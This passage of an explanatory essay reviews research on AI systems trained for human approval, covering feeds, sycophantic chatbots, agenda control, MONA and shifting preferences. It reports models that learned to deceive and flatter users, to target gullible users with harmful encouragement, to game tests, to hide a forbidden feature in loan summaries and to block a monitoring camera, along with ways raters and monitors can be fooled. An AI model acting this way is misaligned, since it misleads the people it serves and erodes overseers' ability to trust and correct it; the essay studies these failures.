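Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones. That is a normative assumption, and data about her scrolling could not confirm it. Someone who reads celebrity gossip after a long day may be giving in to temptation or relaxing the way she wants to. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden would doubt that she has a rational inner self who could settle the question.

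Khambatta and colleagues see personalisation as an answer to paternalism, since a system that learns each person's ideals doesn't need an official to decide what is good for everybody. This is a real advantage, but the company still chooses how to word the question, how much the answers count relative to clicks, and what happens to people who never answer. The last choice matters because very few users change default settings, as Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023) points out. The same essay argues that no feed is neutral. Ranking by clicks isn't neutral either, because it favours people's impulses over their ideals.

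Whoever makes these choices may gain some political influence. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 5,000 users, which suggests that turning on X's algorithmic feed can make people's opinions more conservative, and that the shift persists after they return to a chronological feed.

The hardest case is Milli and colleagues' finding that people approve of a feed that favours their own political side. They suggest that this preference may be partly deliberate, so more reflection wouldn't necessarily remove it. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds that reflect only people's own values would be "a very scary and dark reality". But a platform that shows people more of their opponents than they want, for the good of public debate, is overruling them. Milli and colleagues' tie-breaking rule is a modest compromise, because it only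 chooses between tweets that the user rated equally. Someone who likes hostile tweets will still see them, unless she likes at least ten gentler ones just as much.

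## Does seeking approval lead to manipulation?

A platform that ranks posts by clicks gains from anything that makes people click. Similarly, a platform that ranks posts by approval, a chatbot trained on ratings, and Christiano's approval-directed agent all gain from anything that makes people approve. People's approval depends partly on presentation, so developers who keep whatever earns the most approval select for presentation as well as content, even if nobody intends it.

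Suppose an evaluator's rating of a reply is the reply's value to her plus the effect of its presentation. A reply worth 7 with a plain note gets a 7. A reply worth 5 with a flattering note that adds 3 gets an 8, so she rates the less valuable reply higher.

Selecting for approval can still do more good than harm. If value and presentation vary independently across possible replies, with bell-shaped distributions of equal width, value accounts on average for half of the top-rated reply's lead over a typical one. If presentation varies half as much as value, value accounts for 80% of the lead. In both cases, the top-rated reply is on average better than a typical one, but by less than the difference in their ratings. Selecting for approval is most dangerous when the best content is unwelcome, as it may be when someone asks whether she was wrong to shout at her sister.

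A system can raise approval by choosing how to order and describe the options, or by gradually changing what the evaluator approves of.

### The order of the options

The person with the three email drafts chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 60%. Suppose the assistant shows her two drafts, then shows her the winner alongside the third, and she chooses at her usual rates each time. If C is in the first pair, it has to beat both of the others, which happens 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of the time. If C comes last, it has to win only once. It meets A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, so its chance of winning is

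0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 51%.

| First pair | Last draft | A wins | B wins | C wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | C | 28% | 21% | 51% |
| A and C | B | 28% | 54% | 18% |
| B and C | A | 61% | 21% | 18% |

Whichever draft comes last is the most likely to win. Coming last would help even if her preferences fitted a ranking, because her choices are partly random. If she followed the Bradley–Terry model and chose A over C 84% of the time, moving C to the end would raise its chance of winning from 5% to 20%. But A would still be the most likely winner in every order. The order can change the most likely winner here because her preferences form a cycle.

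Suppose the assistant recommends C, and its developer tests several layouts and keeps the one in which users accept the recommendation most often. If most users are like her, the developer will keep a layout with C last. The developer can do this without knowing about the cycle, the assistant needs no information about it, and each user will have chosen freely at every step.

In voting theory, this power is called agenda control. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), by the political scientist Richard McKelvey, connected it to cycles, and his *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) gave a more general result. The result concerns policies that differ in several ways, such as how much to spend on schools and how much on defence. Except under very restrictive conditions, whoever sets the agenda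 can get from almost any policy to almost any other through a series of majority votes. The final policy can even be one that every voter thinks is worse than some alternative.

The dean's money pump works the same way on a job candidate who doesn't plan ahead. She prefers every swap but ends up worse off than she started.

McKelvey's theorem is about separate voters, each with consistent preferences. It could also apply to one person if she always picked whichever option was better by most of her own standards, because her standards would then play the role of the voters. In practice, agendas are less powerful than the theorem suggests, because steering a group towards the centre of its members' preferences is much easier than steering it away.

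### The choice of words and evidence

An adviser whose pay depended on Macbeth's approval of Duncan's murder would learn to call it "bravely taking the throne". That kind of framing relies on the listener judging the same act differently when it is described differently, but carefully selected true evidence can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models an AI that supplies examples to fit whatever the user already believes. Suppose the user has to find the rule behind some number sequences. She guesses "even numbers going up by two", but the real rule is "any numbers going up". The AI offers 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24. Both follow the real rule, so the AI hasn't told her anything false. But if only one in ten random examples of the real rule would fit her guess, each of these examples multiplies the odds she gives her guess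 by ten. Two examples take her from even odds to 100 to 1. Her only mistake is to assume that the AI chose the examples without regard to her guess.

The paper also tested this on people. Random examples of the real rule exposed participants to numbers that contradicted their guesses, while examples from a sycophantic AI did not. Among 105 people who used a GPT model with its default behaviour, confidence rose by 5.4 points on average, a small change that varied greatly from person to person. These results show how agreeable evidence can lead to unjustified confidence, but not that a model selects evidence to win approval.

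### Changing what people approve of

Suppose a feed earns a point whenever a user approves of a post by saying she wants more like it. She approves of 70% of calm political posts. At first she approves of only 50% of partisan ones, but each one she reads raises that figure by 10 percentage points until it reaches 90%. Over four posts, calm ones earn 2.8 points on average and partisan ones 2.6. Over ten posts, calm ones earn 7 and partisan ones 8. A system that maximises approval over ten posts will show her partisan ones, and by the end she will sincerely approve of them.

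*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains this incentive with a diagram adapted from Evans and Kasirzadeh. Each post earns an immediate reward and also affects the user's state, which affects later rewards. A system that maximises the total reward can therefore gain by changing the user. A system that counts only the next reward gains nothing by changing her future tastes, though it can still exploit her current ones, as clickbait does.

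A system with an incentive to manipulate people may lack the data or ability to do so. Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that changes to recommendation algorithms can affect people's moods, beliefs and preferences, and the experiment on X's feed found a shift in political opinions that persisted after the algorithmic feed was turned off. These studies show that feeds can change people, but not that any algorithm has learned to change them to increase its later rewards. The evidence that algorithms learn to exploit people's existing weaknesses is somewhat better, since platforms have had to deliberately demote clickbait and angry posts.

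In 2023, many platforms seemed to be considering training on long-term measures of success, partly to reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues point out that this could make manipulation worse, because a system that plans further ahead has more opportunity to influence people gradually, which is harder to detect.

### Learning values also teaches weaknesses

Learning a person's values can help an AI influence her more effectively. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that this makes value learning risky, because knowing either a person's wants or her irrationalities helps an AI predict how she will react. They consider knowledge of her irrationalities more dangerous. An AI that knows only what she wants has to offer her something of value to get her cooperation, but one that knows her irrationalities can exploit them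 and give her nothing.

This is awkward for methods that infer values by modelling human error. To work out that the dieter wants to lose weight, they have to learn when she gives in to cake.

Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user each day. Five features of each video relate to her preferences, such as its genre, and five relate to her irrationalities, such as its use of cliffhangers. The chance that she watches to the end is

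exp(−d² − e²),

where d is the distance between the video and her preferences, and e is the distance between the video's tricks and her weaknesses. Watching is worth 10 − 100d² to her, and anything else she might do with the time is worth 0. The tricks therefore make her more likely to keep watching without making the video any better for her.

A system that had information about both users' preferences and their weaknesses, and chose videos to maximise the number watched in full, got users to finish a video 77% of the time. The value to users was about −2.4, so they would have been better off doing something else. A system that always picked the video users would value most got them to finish only 46% of the time, but the value to them was about +3. Of the systems that maximised viewing, the one that started with information only about users' preferences did the least harm. But it learned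 their weaknesses too from which videos they finished, and its choices became worse for them.

The exact figures mean little because they depend on the simulation's formulas. If users had no better use for their time, even the exploitative system might have left them better off. The simulation also rewards viewing rather than approval. A system that sought approval would use the same tricks only if they made people rate the videos more highly as well as finish them. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, the articles that more people chose to read were not the ones that left readers feeling better off. Selecting for considered approval should therefore remove some of the incentive to use such tricks.

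### What separates manipulation from persuasion?

Carroll and colleagues don't give a one-line definition of manipulation, and they say that nobody has found one that commands general agreement. They describe it in terms of four elements, which the table applies to an assistant that puts draft C last:

| Element | What it means | Does it apply to the assistant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incentive | Influencing the person increases the system's reward in training | Yes, if training rewards accepted recommendations |
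| Intent | The system acts as if it were planning how its influence will serve its objective | Not if C came last by chance, but perhaps if the assistant reorders the drafts for each user |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence her | Yes, unless someone tells her about the order |
| Harm | The influence leaves her worse off | Unclear, because her cycle means that no draft is clearly best |

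Covertness is the main difference between manipulation and persuasion. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an attempt to influence her, and meaningfully assents to it, is being persuaded. If she knows about it but doesn't assent, they call it coercion. They treat deception as one kind of manipulation, but manipulation doesn't require lies. For example, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can manipulate you by telling you about real plane crashes.

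All of these elements are hard to test for. Asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes, and people can miss obvious interference, as most participants did when Wu swapped their recorded choices. Harm is hard to establish because people change anyway, so researchers have to decide how someone would have changed without the system. Some covert influence may even be beneficial. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't bother to opt out.

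Flattery is a borderline case of manipulation. Training on ratings rewards a chatbot for flattery, and users may not realise that it would have praised almost anyone. But if someone asks for encouragement and knows that she is getting it, the chatbot may be giving her bad advice without manipulating her.

### Training on simulated users

The clearest evidence that training for approval can produce manipulation comes from simulations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a small version of Llama 3, a language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training made well-rated replies more likely, and the researchers repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. They tried four situations:

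- **Booking a trip.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.
- **Advice about a harmful action.** Users were unsure whether to do something like try smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.
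- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse, and the chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

The first two situations show manipulation, because the chatbot earned better ratings by hiding or omitting information that users needed. The other two are closer to extreme flattery, since the users made clear what they wanted to hear.

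The therapy chatbot also learned which users to flatter. In another version of the experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice, even when it wasn't told that they were gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original. Reading conversations at random could also miss the problem, because a sample of 100 would have a 13% chance of including none of the susceptible users.

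The researchers also let the model write private notes before answering. The notes nearly always justified the harmful reply by appealing to the user's well-being, and quite often expressed a willingness to deceive users for their own good. They may not reflect what produced the answer, so they don't settle whether the model intended to manipulate anyone. The model consistently treated the two groups differently, which is better evidence that its behaviour was not accidental.

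No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic, especially in the advice situation. The experiment therefore shows what behavior training can produce if a few people reward it, but not how many people would reward it. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead real evaluators about whether factual and coding answers were correct.

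*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports a finding by Shen and colleagues that AI agents with hidden incentives changed human users' beliefs in everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term. This is evidence that manipulation can work, but not that training for approval leads to it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

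Users' approval influenced the update twice. First, OpenAI added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Then, before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. Its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

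The episode is good evidence that selecting for approval can make a real product worse while its ratings look good. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update combined several changes, including some to the model's memory of users, and OpenAI doesn't report results for a version that differed only in the new reward. OpenAI describes indiscriminate flattery and bad advice, but gives no sign that the model singled out susceptible users the way the simulated therapist did.

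### Flattering chatbots and real people

Several randomised experiments have measured how flattery affects people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how common flattery was in eleven leading models. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and sided with the user in 51% of a set of disputes in which members of an online forum had agreed that the user was in the wrong.

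The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In an experiment with imaginary conflicts, telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgment.

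These experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot changing people's minds. A later project, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), suggests that this matters. It compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

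Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). Their preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the chatbot was also 0.37 points smaller. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, felt as well understood by them, and were no less humble about their own opinions.

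Another 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity. A developer who selected for this kind of approval would therefore choose the sycophantic chatbot.

In both projects, the researchers instructed the chatbots to be sycophantic, so the results show how flattery affects people and why training might favour it, but not that a model would discover how to manipulate people on its own. The changes over three weeks are small, but they suggest flattery can alter how people judge their other relationships in ways they didn't ask for and may not notice.

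### Approval before regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They searched for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

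In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average. A model that Anthropic trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes favoured the riskier reply. The user ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and the study can't show that the risky features caused the approval. Many users asked the chatbot to make decisions for them or write their personal messages, so its influence was often not covert.

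Some users sent messages the chatbot had written, then told it they regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me". An AI that asked these people again could learn that their approval had been a mistake. Others came to believe conspiracy theories the chatbot had endorsed, and took steps such as ending relationships or moving home. Most of them still held those beliefs and expressed no regret, so asking them again would probably only have confirmed their approval.

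## Can approval be sought without an incentive to manipulate?

The feed that gradually makes its user more partisan benefits from doing so only because her later approval counts. At the start, she approves of 70% of calm political posts and 50% of partisan ones. If the feed scored a plan for ten posts by the views she held when it made the plan, ten calm posts would score 7 and ten partisan ones would score 5. It couldn't raise the score by changing her mind, because her new opinions wouldn't count.

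Christiano's main reply to the charge of manipulation is that an agent that judges each plan by the evaluator's present view can't gain by changing her, whereas one that maximises her future approval can.

### Raising every rating at once

In Christiano's example, an agent chooses between two actions, X and Y. Taking X would make the evaluator raise all her ratings by 0.2, perhaps by putting her in a good mood, but she always rates Y 0.1 higher than X. With some made-up starting ratings, the possibilities are:

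| | Her rating of X | Her rating of Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the agent takes X | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| If the agent takes Y | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that maximizes its rating compares 0.7 for taking X with 0.6 for taking Y, and takes X. An approval-directed agent compares the two ratings within each row. Y's rating is 0.1 higher in both rows, so the agent takes Y whatever it expects her mood to be.

An agent that picks the action with the highest expected rating can have an incentive to manipulate its evaluator. Suppose one action would brainwash her. She now rates it 0.1 and an honest alternative 0.9, but after the brainwashing she would reverse these ratings. If the agent is unsure which version of her will do the rating, it has to average over both. Once it thinks it is more than 50% likely to brainwash her, brainwashing has the higher expected rating, so the agent does it and makes its own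 prediction come true. Christiano proposes asking how she would rate each action if the agent didn't carry it out. He would also keep actions small, so that no single one could contain a whole plan for taking control of the ratings.

An inconsistent evaluator may reverse her ratings without being brainwashed. If her preference between two drafts depends on how the agent describes them, she currently holds two views, and the agent can choose which one she expresses by choosing the description.

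### Tampering with goals and tampering with people

*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) compares approval-directed agents with an earlier solution to a similar problem. An agent that tries to maximise the reward it receives has a reason to take over the system that supplies it. Demski calls this the "easy problem of wireheading", after the idea of wiring an electrode into the brain's pleasure centre. The solution is for the agent to score plans by its current goals. A plan to rewrite those goals then gets a low score because it would not serve them.

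This doesn't help if the agent's goal is to do what a person likes, because the agent can often influence what she likes. Demski calls this the "hard problem". Approval-directed agents apply the same solution to the person's judgment, by having her evaluate each action as she is now. She would presumably reject a plan to brainwash her, even if she would be delighted with it afterwards.

Demski points out that this raises two new problems. One is whether to trust the agent's model of the evaluator. She can't inspect every option the agent considers, so a learned stand-in has to do most of the judging, and it may be wrong about unfamiliar cases. Demski illustrates how hard such errors are to remove with an AI that learns what "building a bridge" means from labelled examples. The hypothesis that the phrase means "whatever people labelled as building a bridge" will always fit the labels at least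 as well as the intended meaning, so more labels can't rule it out. Demski suggests also asking people about imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling anything, but the AI would then have to explain its ideas in terms they understood. A stand-in for the evaluator could go wrong in the same way, by learning to predict what someone will record as her approval instead of what she approves of.

The other problem is how such an agent can compete with one that plans ahead for itself. Even a perfect stand-in knows no more than the evaluator does. Suppose an agent is designing a drug and its best idea depends on chemistry the evaluator has never studied. If she rejects every idea she can't follow, she will lose some of the best ones, but if she approves them on trust, her approval no longer protects her.

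### Searching for the highest rating

Even an agent with no interest in changing the evaluator may look for actions that she overrates. Christiano's *In defense of maximization* describes a system that usually acts without human involvement. The evaluator reviews a small fraction of its proposed actions before they happen, and the system always chooses the action she would approve of most if it came up for review. Christiano admits that the word "most" can be unsettling, because the top-rated proposal may be one she misunderstands or may come with an argument that exploits her weaknesses. In an extreme case, merely viewing the proposal could compromise her computer and hand over control of the ratings.

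The danger grows with the number of descriptions the agent considers. Suppose one description in a million would completely mislead the evaluator. An agent that considers 100 descriptions has a 0.01% chance of finding one. An agent that considers ten million will find about ten, and will rank them above every honest proposal. It can do this without intending to deceive, because it only picks the description with the highest predicted rating.

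Christiano makes four points in reply:

- The evaluator approves of actions, not outcomes, which leaves fewer ways for things to go wrong. The remaining dangers are mostly deliberate misunderstandings and attacks on the evaluator.
- Equally capable AI systems can help her by pointing out misunderstandings and raising objections. She could, for example, moderate an argument between two agents with rival proposals.
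- Slightly weaker systems can look for flaws in the review process beforehand. This matters most for flaws that would do irreversible damage the first time anything exploited them.
- The agent's own thinking can be approval-directed. If the evaluator disapproves of searching for misleading proposals, the agent won't carry out the search.

The last point would remove the problem instead of defending against it, but the agent can't ask for approval of every step in a calculation. Christiano says the process has to end somewhere, perhaps in routines weaker than the evaluator. He thinks the biggest open question is whether an AI's thinking could plausibly be organised this way. He knows of no credible, concrete scenario in which maximising approval is especially dangerous, but he would still be more comfortable with agents that didn't use their ingenuity to exploit people.

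The case for having other AI systems help a person check an agent's proposals is strongest when flaws are easier to spot than to hide. This is often true of ordinary work, such as checking a proof. It is less clear when the agent has chosen a proposal for its effect on the person checking it. The helpers may also be learning to win that person's approval.

### Making a goal impossible to influence

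*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goals while already acting on them. Its example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if banking is the right career for the child, but becoming a doctor is worth only 1 if medicine is the right career. The child can ask either parent and accepts the first answer as final.

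If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her own goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning *riggable*. If the parents always agree, learning is *uninfluenceable*, because asking only reveals a fact that she can't change.

A learning process can be *unriggable* but still open to influence. The agent can't change what it learns on average, but it can change what it learns in a particular case. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess and gives it the goal of winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the colours. It will still have a 50% chance of wanting white to win, but it will always want its own side to lose, which is much easier than winning.

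Riggable learning can even lead an agent to do something that is worse for every goal it might have. If asking her mother costs the child one point whichever career is right, she will still ask her mother, because she then gets 9 as a banker, while asking her father would get her only 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process would produce behaviour like this under some relabelling of its possible rewards.

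One proposal is to make learning uninfluenceable by basing the goal on what would have happened without the agent. For example, an agent told to pursue the goal that a person will write down in an hour can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by doing this if it is instead told to pursue the goal the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, because the agent's own note is not evidence of what the person would have written.

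To test this, they simulated the child as an agent on a small grid. The agent could visit either parent before collecting money or a stethoscope, and each move reduced its reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one. The standard agent acted on whichever answer it got, while the other agent used the answer the mother would have given if the agent had simply gone to ask her.

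| What the parents would say | What the standard agent did | Its true reward | Reward of the other agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visited the mother for an answer it could already predict | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoided both parents and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asked the father because he was closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
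| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying. The agent could predict that either parent would say "doctor", but until one of them did, its learning rule gave banking a 50% chance of being the right career, so the agent did better by its own measure if it never asked.

An assistant could rig the evaluator's choice in a similar way. If draft C is the easiest to write, the assistant can wait to ask her until a day when she favours C. To prevent this, the developer could define her preference as the draft she would have chosen at noon on Monday if the assistant had been switched off. That definition gives one answer even if her preferences change daily, but it excludes anything she would have learned from the assistant, such as the fact that draft C gets a date wrong.

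Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge another drawback. A learning process that people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, so people would have to get the details right in advance. Christiano, by contrast, values approval-directed agents partly because people can correct them later.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A simpler way to remove the incentive to influence later ratings is to stop counting them. A feed that chose each political post only for its immediate approval would keep picking calm posts.

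But an agent that considers only its next reward won't do useful work whose benefits come later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to fill this gap with the evaluator's foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects later. MONA replaces the later rewards with approval:

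score of an action = immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner, one of the researchers, explained that the immediate reward mostly measures outcomes, so it is often zero for intermediate steps. At those steps, the agent learns mainly from approval. It can still carry out a long plan, but only if each step makes sense to the evaluator when the agent takes it.

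Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three situations where an agent could cheat over several steps:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned points for correct tests and for passing them, but not for thorough tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its scores were high, but its programs did badly on better tests. The model trained with MONA had lower scores and wrote better programs.
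- **Assessing loans.** A model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to accept or reject it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It called a Welsh applicant's debt "very low" but wrote that an otherwise identical English applicant's finances needed "careful consideration". With MONA, nationality had no effect on its decisions, and it did about as well as it could without that information.
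- **Pushing boxes.** An agent on a small grid was meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw this happen. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in two boxes.

Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far ahead training looked, so the comparison is fair in an important respect. But the researchers designed the tasks to allow cheating, and in the coding task they told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. In the loan task, a monitor was supposed to penalise any mention of nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions and the model still hid the nationality, so the penalty can't fully explain the hiding.

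MONA's protection depends on keeping approval separate from what happens next. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on how a fixed copy of the model would use each summary. The trained model soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decision, and the cheating returned. Cheating could also return if the evaluator consulted a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and forecast a high reward, and the evaluator would then approve of the summary without knowing why the forecast was high.

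This is a reason to be cautious about collecting ratings after the outcome, although doing so greatly reduced regret among the shoppers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues. Hindsight ratings help when a single answer flatters or misleads someone, but they also reward an agent for arranging outcomes that merely look good. Farquhar and colleagues would keep approval based on foresight and use other methods against flattery, which MONA can't prevent. They prove that MONA removes the agent's incentive to control later situations and rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to win approval for its present action, which it can do by misleading the evaluator about where the action will lead.

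*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a position paper, argues for relying on outcomes instead. A system can raise its ratings by flattering the evaluator, but if it is judged on outcomes, it can exploit only the gap between the outcome and its measurement. The blocked camera shows how much an agent can do with such a gap, and for a reply to a difficult email, it isn't clear what to measure. The paper suggests checking the steps a system takes as well as the result. The purest example is validating a formal mathematical proof, which leaves no room for cheating.

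MONA also makes agents less capable in some ways. In a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because nobody would have approved of it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought could do only limited harm, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

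It is also unclear how well MONA works with a learned stand-in for the evaluator. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the box-pushing task. In the original researchers' data for one version of the task, agents cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA with perfect approval. Heath's best agent with learned approval didn't cheat either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath's agent trained for only 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. It may have been too poorly trained to cheat, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

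### Which version of her should judge?

People's preferences can also change for good reasons, and an AI that always follows a person's present view may hold them back. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant should order the food if her present view always counts, but refuse if her original view counts, even if she has had years to reconsider.

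Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values being shown conspiracy theories at −100 at first, and at 100 once he believes them. An AI that adds up his satisfaction at each moment loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on every later one, so converting him gives a net gain from the third step on. They prove that, in simple cases with one irreversible change, influencing the person is always worthwhile for such an AI over a long enough horizon if the changed person would be more satisfied on average.

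Judging everything by Bob's original view avoids this, but it can hold him to that view even after he changes his mind. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest, it will try to convert him back. Asking him again from time to time might not help, because if he still believes the theories, he will ask for more.

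Following the original view can also make someone miserable. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's work, wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and to remain one.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI. Each gives a different answer to the question of whose judgment counts:

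| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards the AI for making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so the AI has even more reason to change her |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can freeze her views or leave her unhappy later |
| Natural shifts | That of the person she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her do better than that |
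| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must not alter how she changes | Often leaves the AI with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Ignores later costs and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged reward | That of one version of her, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | That of every version of her the AI could bring about | Often allows only inaction |

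Short horizons don't solve the problem by themselves. Clickbait gives a user a little more satisfaction now but makes her trust the feed less later, so a system that optimises only for the next step will always choose it. A longer horizon would take the loss of trust into account. MONA relies on the evaluator's foresight to catch such cases, which works only if the evaluator recognises clickbait when rating it.

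*ParetoUD* is the most cautious of the eight. It allows the AI to influence someone only if no version of her that the AI could bring about would be worse off, by that version's own standards, than if the AI did nothing. Among the plans that pass this test, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making things worse for another. In Bob's case, the only plan that passes is doing nothing. The same may be true for the dieter, since hiding the cake would displease her at the party and offering it would displease her the next morning.

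Ruling out all influence would also rule out much of what people want from an AI, such as teaching or therapy. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's ratings could equally fit a case in which the influence seems desirable. For example, a pupil might hate maths lessons at first and later be glad of them. An AI therefore can't tell from the ratings whether it is educating someone or manipulating them.

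Freezing preferences could also affect more than one person. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects that personalised assistants target a user's current preferences without allowing for changes in the user or in society. An assistant could avoid this by following some changes and ignoring others. In their kidney experiment, Keswani and colleagues suggest following a change that reflects a well-formed view, but perhaps not one that happens because the person has stopped considering all the information. To apply this rule, an AI has to know why someone's preferences changed, which the experiment's data often couldn't show.

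*Constructive Alignment* accepts that an AI will shape people's preferences and proposes limits on how it does so. Among other things, people should endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should rest on sound evidence. These limits would allow maths lessons and rule out Bob's conversion, provided that someone other than the converted Bob decides whether to endorse it.
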